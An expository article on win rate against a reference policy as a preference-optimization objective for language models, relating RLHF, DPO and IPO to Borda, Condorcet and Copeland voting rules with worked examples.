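# Win rate against a reference policy as a preference optimization objective

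## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and reference policies

Win rate against a reference policy is a training objective for language models. The model and a fixed source, called the reference policy, each answer the same prompt, and a person picks the better answer. The model's win rate is the chance that the person picks its answer. Training adjusts the model to raise that chance, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

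Most researchers know win rate as an evaluation metric. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and reported that labelers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons and then trained the language model to score well on it, rather than training for win rate directly. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) also started from pairwise comparisons but made win rate itself the training objective.

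### Collecting comparisons

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking yielded one comparison per pair of responses, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

Later collections are larger and draw on more models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Each prompt came with two responses from different models in a pool of 17. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from the first response being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie.

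How developers process the annotations also matters. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another and dropped any pair where those three differed by more than two points. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent deployments record only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. A 60–40 split then enters the training data as 100–0, so the model trains on more lopsided preferences than people expressed.

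### What a preference probability averages over

P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′ on a given prompt. It satisfies P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Azar and colleagues define it as an average over people, each of whom either prefers y or doesn't, which makes P(y ≻ y′) the share who prefer y.

Real labels mix in more than that. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put everything that sways a judgment but never reaches the learning algorithm into one variable z, which they call hidden context. If u(y, z) is the utility of response y in context z, then

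P(y ≻ y′) = the probability, over random z, that u(y, z) > u(y′, z),

with ties counting as one half. The annotator's identity is part of z. So is a passing mood, or a fact that the annotator can see and the model can't.

Preference probabilities partly reflect disagreement between people. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two independent labelers agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², where P is the probability that a labeler prefers the more popular response. If P were the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement would imply a P of about 0.84. Real pairs vary from near-unanimous to evenly split.

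People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses a second time after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the sample is tiny and the topic is narrow (how a model should use what it remembers about a user). The task also has too little in common with InstructGPT's for the difference between the two studies' figures to measure "real" disagreement. Still, the noise within a single person's judgments is clearly not negligible.

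Preference data also depends on the criterion annotators think they should apply. The 3,603 annotators of the Community Alignment dataset (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) were told to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric, while Wang and colleagues told annotators of code to check for comments and established style. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling them turns the criterion into hidden context. If a refusal wins 90% of the time on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, pooling the two in equal parts gives a preference probability of 0.55, which measures neither. InstructGPT's training data and final evaluation also measured somewhat different things, because labelers put helpfulness first in the former and truthfulness and harmlessness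 first in the latter.

A preference probability of 0.6 could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer y, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses y 60% of the time. If each person makes only one anonymous comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

### The opponent and the starting model

A policy, π, is a model treated as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y) is the probability that it answers the prompt with y. Win-rate training also uses an *opponent distribution*, μ, which supplies the responses that the policy's responses are compared against, and a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is the starting model. The penalty for drift measures the policy's distance from π_ref.

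Changing μ can change each response's win rate, because a response that does well against one set of opponents may do badly against another. Changing π_ref leaves every response's win rate the same but gives the policy a different starting point, which makes some responses easier to reach and others harder.

Papers often merge the opponent policy with the policy that anchors the penalty. The objective's usual name adds to the confusion, because the reference policy in "win rate against a reference policy" is, strictly speaking, the opponent. Azar and colleagues keep μ and π_ref separate in their formulas but at one point call μ the reference policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses μ for the policy that anchors the penalty, and adds that this could be the policy that generated the data. The clearest statement is probably in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through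 Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), where μ generates the responses that people compare and π_ref is an initial policy with broadly acceptable behavior.

The opponent in a comparison is easily confused with the model that anchors the drift penalty because one model can fill both roles. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from models that Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The training penalized drift from one such model, and the main evaluation used another as the opponent. With public datasets, the opponents and the anchor can be unrelated. Someone who trains a new model on HelpSteer3-Preference uses responses from 17 other models, which may not include the starting model.

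### The Bradley–Terry model and the two stages of RLHF

A table of preference probabilities has an entry for every pair of responses, far too many to collect. The standard shortcut assumes that each response has a single number, its reward r(y), and that only differences in reward matter:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, a reward gap of about 0.41 gives 0.6, and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*).

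The assumption is strong because it requires odds to multiply. If y beats y′ at odds of 2 to 1 and y′ beats y″ at 3 to 1, then y must beat y″ at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that the whole model follows from this rule alone, which I. J. Good proposed in 1955. No choice of rewards can make the model fit data that break the rule.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the data, where the annotator preferred response y_w to y_l. It then trains the policy to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing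 onto a handful of high-reward responses.

### The KL penalty and its solution

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The divergence of π from π_ref is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If π_ref spreads its probability evenly over three responses and π puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is log 3, or about 1.10. If π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces, the divergence is infinite.

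Now take any score f(y) for responses, and look for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) f(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the weight τ > 0 sets how much divergence costs. The answer has a simple closed form, and the derivation is short. Define a new distribution

q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(f(y)/τ) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives f(y) = τ log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Put this into J and the π_ref terms cancel:

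J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = q. So the best policy is q, or, leaving out the constant,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(f(y)/τ).

The new policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its score divided by τ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a response that π_ref never gives stays at zero whatever its score. With a large τ, the policy stays close to π_ref. As τ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response that π_ref can give. Even small gaps in score can have a large effect. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring of two responses by about 7 at τ = 0.1, and by about 22,000 at τ = 0.02.

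(Notation varies here as well. Rafailov and colleagues write β for what is here τ, while Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/τ, so a large β means a cautious policy in one paper and an aggressive one in the other.)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the same formula for the reward. If the best policy π for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), then r(y) equals τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the remaining expression for the reward in the first-stage loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their basic method, both responses in a pair come from π_ref. When they reuse a public dataset whose source model isn't available, they approximate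 π_ref by training a model on the preferred responses.

### Majorities, cycles and a running example

Two terms from voting theory help describe a table of preference probabilities. The table is *transitive* if the responses can be ordered so that each beats or ties with every response after it (P ≥ 1/2). A *majority cycle* makes such an ordering impossible, because a majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x. This can happen even when every individual's ranking is consistent. In the classic case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to Nicolas de Condorcet in 1785, a third of the group ranks the options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y, so each majority in the cycle is two thirds. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the same pattern with unequal groups, where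 the cycle still occurs as long as each group is less than half the population.

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each other response taken singly. There can be at most one, since two such responses would each have to beat the other, and in a cycle like Condorcet's there is none. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also admits responses that merely tie; Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, require strict majorities.)

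For example, a prompt asking whether it is safe to double a dose of medicine after missing one might have three possible responses: a direct answer (A), a cautious answer (B) and a refusal (C). From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% think the direct answer is reckless and rank them B, C, A. Each entry in the table gives the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's.

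| | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (direct)** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B (cautious)** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **C (refusal)** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

A is the Condorcet winner because it wins 60% of comparisons against each rival. The majority preferences in the table are transitive, with A first, B second and C third.

This table still doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the infinite reward gap implied by everyone preferring B to C is not the only reason. Suppose one annotator in a hundred preferred C to B, so that the odds of B beating C were 99 to 1. The odds of A beating B are 1.5 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so A should beat C more than 99% of the time, but it does so only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues call a table *strongly transitive* if, for any three responses in order of preference, the first beats the third with at least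 as high a probability as the first beats the second or the second beats the third. Every Bradley–Terry table has this property. This one lacks it because B beats C with probability 1 but A beats C with probability only 0.6, since some annotators rank A last, below even the refusal.

The win-rate objective needs no rewards and can work from such a table as it stands. It asks for the policy whose responses annotators prefer most often, on average, to responses drawn from μ, after subtracting τ times the policy's divergence from π_ref. With E for the average over the random draws of y and y′, the policy should maximize, for each prompt,

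E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[P(y ≻ y′)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

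## The average win rate of a response is its Borda score

The first term of the objective averages over two random draws, one from the policy and one from the opponent distribution. Averaging over the opponent alone gives each response a score of its own:

S(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[P(y ≻ y′)].

This is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random response from μ. The policy's win rate is the average of S over the policy's own responses:

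E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[P(y ≻ y′)] = Σ_y π(y) Σ_{y′} μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′) = Σ_y π(y) S(y).

The table of preference probabilities therefore affects training only through one number per response, so much of the information in it is lost. For example, in Condorcet's three-way cycle, uniform μ gives every response a score of 1/2, just as if everyone were indifferent between all three.

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives a response with the highest S, since an average can't exceed its largest term. With the penalty, S replaces f in the closed form from the previous section, so π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(S(y)/τ).

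### Borda's points rule

The score comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's *On elections by ballot*, which he presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770 and which appeared in print in 1784. Borda wanted to show that the candidate with the most votes can be the one the voters like least. In his example, eight of 21 electors rank candidate A first, seven rank B first and six rank C first, so A wins an ordinary election. But the 13 who voted for B or C all rank A last, so A would lose to either rival by 13 to 8.

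Borda's remedy was to have electors rank all the candidates, with one point for last place, two for second-to-last, and so on. He justified the equal steps by arguing that if an elector ranks B between A and C, nobody has a reason to place B closer to one than to the other. Under this scoring, C gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, which reverses the original result.

He also proved that two-way contests lead to the same ranking. Starting the points at 0 instead of 1 lowers every total by 21. An elector who ranks a candidate k-th out of m then awards m − k points, which is also the number of rivals that the elector ranks lower. A candidate's total therefore equals the number of votes the candidate would receive across all their two-way contests. In the example, these totals are 26 for C, 21 for B and 16 for A.

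The link to win rate is now a matter of rescaling. Suppose n annotators rank m responses, T(y) is the number of points that y gets when last place earns 0, and μ is uniform. Then

S(y) = (T(y)/n + 1/2) / m,

where the 1/2 comes from y meeting itself. S rises with T, so the two give the same ranking.

(Borda wasn't the first to think of the rule. Electowiki's *Borda count* credits Nicholas of Cusa with it in 1433, and adds that the French Academy used it from 1784 until Napoleon put a stop to it.)

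Borda preferred ranked ballots to two-way contests because the number of contests grows quickly with the number of candidates. For language models, two-way comparisons are more practical because people can compare two responses but can't rank every possible one.

S generalizes Borda's rule in two ways. It requires only preference probabilities, not rankings, and these could come from people whose choices are inconsistent. It also allows μ to be non-uniform, and Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score against whatever distribution supplies the comparison responses. An annotator who ranks the responses then gives y the total μ-probability of those ranked below it, plus half of y's own probability, so y gains much more by overtaking a common response than a rare one. Borda's argument for equal steps doesn't justify these unequal ones, which reflect how often some model produces a response,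 not what any annotator thinks of it.

### How a Condorcet winner can lose

In the example of the missed dose of medicine, uniform μ gives

- A (direct): (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567
- B (cautious): (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.633
- C (refusal): (0.4 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.300

B has the highest Borda score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B and A is the Condorcet winner. This is because everyone prefers B to the refusal, C, but only 60% prefer A to it. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, the trained policy would give B about 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%.

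If the refusal weren't among the opponents, A would score 0.55 and B 0.45. So a response that nobody ranks first determines which of the other two wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same preferences in an example with five people and three colors. The Borda points are 7, 6 and 2, and adding the weakest color changes the winner there too.

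How far can the Borda score depart from the majority's view? One identity gives a partial answer:

Σ_y μ(y) S(y) = 1/2.

The left side is the chance that one draw from μ beats another independent draw from μ. Swapping the two draws changes nothing, so this chance is 1/2. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses this fact in the form of a fixed sum of Borda scores, which implies that the winner scores at least the average.

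Suppose a response loses to every other response by majority, and μ gives some probability to its rivals. Its score averages win rates below 1/2 and possibly the 1/2 it gets against itself, so the score is below 1/2. The average score under μ is 1/2, so some other response must score at least 1/2. The losing response therefore never ranks first for any such μ. This rules out the failure Borda complained about, in which the ordinary election picked such a candidate.

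The same reasoning in reverse shows that a Condorcet winner always scores above 1/2. This guarantee is much weaker, because another response can score higher, as B does here. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ ranks the Condorcet winner first for every table.

An above-average Borda score is enough for the Condorcet winner to win if the scoring happens in rounds, but the win-rate objective has only one round. Nanson's method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes, removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score, recalculates the scores among the remaining candidates and repeats. A Condorcet winner is above average in every round, so it never drops out. In the medicine example, the method removes the refusal first and the cautious answer second, which leaves A.

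The conflict can't arise if the table is strongly transitive, as *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves for the ordinary Borda score. Let a be the Condorcet winner, i any other response and j any opponent. If i beats or ties with j, strong transitivity means that a beats j at least as reliably as i does. If i loses to j, a does better because it never loses. So a does at least as well as i against every opponent, and therefore on average under any μ.

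### Should the Borda winner win?

In 1785 Condorcet objected that the method of "a celebrated Geometer", whom he didn't name, could go against the majority, as Barnett recounts in *The French Connection*. In his example with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B wins on Borda points, 109 to 101. B wins under any scale that gives more points for first place than for second, because B has 39 first places and 31 seconds, while A has 31 firsts and 39 seconds.

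According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Donald Saari replies that 33 of the 81 voters form two balanced cycles, whose opinions should cancel. Of the other 48, 28 rank B first and 20 rank A first. But the 33 voters in the cycles prefer A to B by 21 to 12, which gives A its one-vote majority, so whether to ignore them is more or less the original dispute. Condorcet's example is also a very close race. The medicine example is a stronger objection to Borda because 60% of annotators rank A first, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should return the majority's choice in such a case.

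The best modern argument for Borda is probably that rankings carry some information about how much people care. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, considers an observer who has no advance information that distinguishes the alternatives. If someone ranks z between x and y, the observer should expect a larger difference in utility between x and y than if z were above or below both. With three alternatives, x and y span the person's whole range of utility when z is in the middle, and only part of it otherwise. In the medicine example, the 40% who prefer B to A put the refusal between the two, while the 60% who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, so the minority may well care more about the difference.

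Maskin develops this into a theorem. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Maskin also lets it depend on how many alternatives each person places between them, and proves that the Borda count is then the only continuous rule that satisfies a few other mild axioms. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many. The theorem supports win rate only when μ is uniform, because one of the axioms requires the rule to treat all alternatives alike.

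A separate argument applies to prompts that have a best answer, which annotators sometimes misjudge. Condorcet believed that the majority winner, if there is one, is the response most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that this isn't strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a more accurate estimate.

The kind of response that tends to win under Borda is less controversial. Halpern and colleagues describe it as the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note that polarizing responses fall in the ranking. They also cite Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's classic criticism that Borda favors bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Both descriptions fit the cautious answer, which every annotator ranks first or second. Being acceptable to everyone seems like a decent reason to choose a response that gives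 medical advice, but a much weaker reason to choose a joke or a poem.

The dependence on other candidates looks more serious for language models than for elections. Maskin gives an example in which 55% of voters rank y, x, z and 45% rank x, z, y, so x wins. If the 45% move z to the bottom, y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Maskin can defend this because the move reveals something about the voters. But a developer can change the winner by changing μ, even if no annotator's opinion has changed.

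### Estimating the score

We can estimate S(y) without knowing any individual preference probability. We draw a response from μ, ask a random annotator whether it or y is better, and record 1 if they choose y, 0 if they choose the other response, and 1/2 if they call a tie or the drawn response is y itself. The expected result is S(y), so the average over K independent comparisons is an unbiased estimate. Its standard error is at most 0.5/√K, or 0.05 for 100 comparisons.

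That is too imprecise to separate close competitors. In the medicine example, A and B differ by 0.067, and this difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 280 draws for each response. No developer could collect that many for every response to every prompt, so a model has to generalize from sparse comparisons, and its errors replace much of the sampling noise.

### Borda Best-of-N

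The score can also select responses without any training of the policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, test a procedure that they call Borda Best-of-N:

1. Draw N responses to the prompt from π_ref.
2. Ask a preference model for the probability that each response beats each other one.
3. Average each response's probabilities against the other N − 1.
4. Return the response with the highest average.

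The third step estimates S with μ = π_ref. Leaving out the comparison of a response with itself doesn't affect the ranking.

Hosseini and colleagues compare this with two selectors that aim for a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of the N responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. Best-of-Nash solves for the equilibrium directly, and Nash Mirror Descent approaches it through repeated small updates. All three selectors used the same preference model and 64 responses per prompt (2,016 pairs) from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The test used 100 prompts from each of the datasets TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each selected response with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair in both orders, and if the two judgments disagreed, the pair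 counted as a draw, worth half a win.

| Win rate against the reference answer | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Borda Best-of-N | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |

Borda selection achieves nearly all of the improvement. It trails Best-of-Nash by about one point on two datasets and by 3.1 on UltraFeedback. With 100 prompts per dataset, a one-point gap is about one prompt, so these differences are weak evidence that the equilibrium methods are better. Selection and evaluation also use different opponents. The procedure picks responses that do well against the starting model's other attempts, and the judge then compares them with a single reference answer.

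Hosseini and colleagues explain the similarity by checking how often the selectors could differ. In 73.8% of the 64-response samples, the Borda winner also beat every other candidate by majority, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. They caution that this is a property of the data and that Borda selection has no guarantee in the remaining 26.2%. Those cases include samples with no Condorcet winner and samples where Borda selects a different response from the Condorcet winner, so the rate of Borda–Condorcet conflict is at most 26.2% and could be far lower. A preference model predicted all of these majorities, and the conflict might be more or less common with human annotators.

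## Functions applied to the preference probability: the ΨPO family

Win rate gives a rise in preference probability from 0.50 to 0.60 the same value as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99. Azar and colleagues make this a choice by passing every preference probability through a non-decreasing function Ψ before averaging. For each prompt, the policy then maximizes

E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

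They call this family of objectives ΨPO, for Ψ-preference optimization. As before, averaging over the opponents alone gives each response a score,

g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))],

and the earlier derivation works with g in place of f, so the best policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ). If Ψ(p) = p, then g is the Borda score and the objective is KL-penalized win rate. Azar and colleagues call this case identity preference optimization (IPO), a name that also covers their loss for fitting it to labeled pairs.

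Only the shape of Ψ matters, because adding a constant to Ψ doesn't change the policy and doubling Ψ has the same effect as halving τ.

### Four choices of Ψ

The table shows how much Ψ(p) rises when p rises by 0.10 from three different starting values. The overall scale of Ψ is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Ψ(p) | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.89 → 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
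| Identity: p | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logit: log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Log: log p | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Step: 0 below 1/2, 1 above | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The identity neither stretches nor compresses anything.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99, so it stretches differences near 0 and 1 more than those in the middle. Moving from 0.99 to 0.9933 raises the logit by about as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.60.

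The log has slope 1/p, so it stretches differences only near 0. A heavy loss therefore lowers a response's average score more than a decisive win raises it. A response that wins 10% of the time against one opponent and 90% against another averages −1.20, while one that wins half the time against both averages −0.69. Both have the same win rate, and the logit also scores them equally.

The step function (with the value 1/2 at p = 1/2) has the same value for all probabilities on the same side of 1/2, so a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

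With uniform μ, the responses about the missed dose of medicine get these scores:

| Ψ | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | B |
| Logit | 0.270 | +∞ | −∞ | B |
| Log | −0.572 | −0.536 | −∞ | B |
| Step | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 | A |

B leads under the first three functions because of its unanimous win over C, the refusal, but the three functions weight that win differently. If some annotators switched to preferring C to B and every comparison with A stayed the same, B would keep its lead as long as P(B ≻ C) was above 0.77 under the logit, 0.80 under the identity, and 0.90 under the log, which rewards decisive wins least. So at P(B ≻ C) = 0.85, B is first under the logit and the identity, and A is first under the log and the step.

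### The logit and the RLHF reward

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logit gives the same policy as RLHF. Azar and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose that P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Since σ(t)/(1 − σ(t)) = e^t, the odds that y beats y′ are exp(r(y) − r(y′)), and so

Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′).

Averaging over opponents gives

g(y) = r(y) − E_{y′∼μ}[r(y′)].

The last term is the same for every y, so the score equals the RLHF reward up to a constant, which does not affect the optimal policy. The result also covers DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF. Changing μ changes only the constant, so the choice of opponents does not affect the optimal policy either.

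When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average logit and the reward that RLHF fits can rank responses differently. Azar and colleagues give a four-response example that comes close to showing this. The fourth response beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but beats the third and the fourth with probability only 0.25 each. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favored the fourth response and DPO favored the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 preference probability.

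This explanation doesn't quite work if opponents are drawn uniformly. The fourth response then has a higher average logit than the first, 0.82 compared with 0.60. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the exact probabilities also ranks the fourth above the first, because it orders responses by their Borda scores, as Halpern and colleagues explain. DPO's choice in the experiment therefore probably came from the sampling or the optimization, not from the objective.

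The concern about extreme probabilities is still justified. If the 0.99 were 0.996, the first response would have the highest average logit, even though its win rate would rise by only 0.0015 and 75% of annotators would still prefer the fourth response to it. The fitted reward would still be higher for the fourth, so RLHF and ΨPO with the logit would disagree.

### When a preference is unanimous

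At P = 1 the logit is infinite, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from π_ref. Azar and colleagues consider two responses, y and y′, where everyone prefers y. Under the logit, the optimal policy never gives y′, whatever the value of τ. Under the identity, τ still controls how far the policy moves. If μ and π_ref are uniform, the scores of y and y′ are 3/4 and 1/4, so the policy gives y with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

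In the medicine example, the logit makes the policy give B every time, however large τ is and however rarely the starting model gave B, as long as it sometimes did. Everyone prefers B to the refusal, and that unanimous preference also makes the policy choose B over A, even though B loses to A 60–40.

Because most pairs have few labels, unanimous data is common even if truly unanimous preferences are rare. If 80% of people prefer y, three random annotators will all choose y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With a single annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 1.

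Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF copes with this because its reward models underfit. The ideal reward gap is infinite, but regularization keeps the fitted gap finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from π_ref. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, although stopping training early can help. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) prove in *Differential Voting* that the logistic loss has no finite minimizer for a pair with P = 1, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of the gap then depends on when training stops and how strong the regularization is, so τ alone no longer sets the distance from π_ref.

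The log has this problem only at P = 0, where it is −∞; at P = 1 it is 0. In the medicine example, a policy trained with the log never refuses at any τ, but it still splits its probability between A and B. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, it gives B 59% of the time and A 41%.

Azar and colleagues conclude that Ψ should be bounded and choose the identity as a particularly natural case. Their argument supports any bounded function, including the step, but the identity has a practical advantage because a single label is an unbiased estimate of P. Applying a nonlinear Ψ directly to single labels doesn't work. Each label is 0 or 1, so the average of Ψ over labels is Ψ(0) + P · (Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)), which is linear in P. Using a nonlinear Ψ therefore requires first estimating P, either from several labels per pair or from a model that predicts preferences.

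### The step and majority labels

With the step function, a response's score is the probability that it beats a response drawn from μ by majority, plus half the probability that it ties, including with itself. If μ is uniform, this ranks responses by their number of majority wins, which is the *Copeland rule*. If μ gives every response some probability, a Condorcet winner always comes first, because it beats all the others and each of them loses at least once. Chen and colleagues showed that no fixed μ guarantees this for win rate.

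Developers who keep only the majority's label for each pair are applying the step function, perhaps without deliberately choosing to. Maximizing win rate on these labels is exactly ΨPO with the step function. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to these labels also produces the Copeland ranking. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* for a loss that includes each pair once with its majority label, and they recommend the method, which they call Copeland RLHF.

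Applying a step function to the preference probability gives the same ranking as Copeland RLHF, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward to majority labels, but the scores differ in size. The step function keeps scores between 0 and 1. With majority labels, a Condorcet winner never loses in the data, so its Bradley–Terry reward has no finite optimum. Copeland RLHF therefore worsens the problem of unanimous preferences by making every preference look unanimous.

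Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well despite violating several voting axioms. Usually only one person labels each pair, so every observed preference is 0 or 1, and they prove that RLHF then ranks the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels first, if there is one. This may not be the population's Condorcet winner. In the medicine example, suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24, so B is the Condorcet winner of the labels more often than A. More generally, a response's expected number of wins under single labels is the sum of its preference probabilities, so on average this scheme reproduces the Borda ranking, not Copeland's.

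Collecting several labels per pair helps, but slowly. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three annotators chooses A only 65% of the time. Such an error does more harm under the step function than under the identity, because a small change in an estimate near 1/2 can move the score from 0 to 1.

An and colleagues want developers to choose a voting rule openly by choosing a loss. They propose a smooth version of the step, tanh(k(p − 1/2)), where p is the preference probability that the reward model predicts and a larger k gives a sharper step. A small penalty on squared reward gaps keeps the optimum finite. They prove that, for a single pair, the best reward gap favors the majority's choice.

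This loss probably does not yield the Copeland rule when there are more than two responses. As the step becomes sharper, the loss amounts to a count of the labels that the learned ranking contradicts. Minimizing this count gives a different voting rule, Kemeny's, for which An and colleagues propose a separate loss. Both rules rank a Condorcet winner first, so the difference matters mainly for the rest of the ranking and when majority preferences form a cycle.

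### Functions applied to the finished score

ΨPO applies its function inside the average over opponents. One can instead compute the win rate S(y) first and then apply a strictly increasing function Φ, which gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Φ(S(y))/τ). Φ preserves the order of the scores, so the same response still scores highest. It changes only how the penalized policy spreads its probability.

At P(B ≻ C) = 0.85, averaging the logs puts A first, while taking the log of the average win rate leaves B first. In the original example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform π_ref, the policy that uses the log of the average win rate chooses B 75% of the time and A 25%, compared with 65% and 33% under plain win rate. The refusal keeps a tiny probability because its average win rate isn't zero.

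In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) allow any strictly increasing function to be applied to the preference probability before averaging, and call the result h-win rate. They exclude functions applied to the average itself because they require each comparison to count in proportion to how often it occurs. Two recent training methods do apply functions to the average, for reasons largely unrelated to which response should win.

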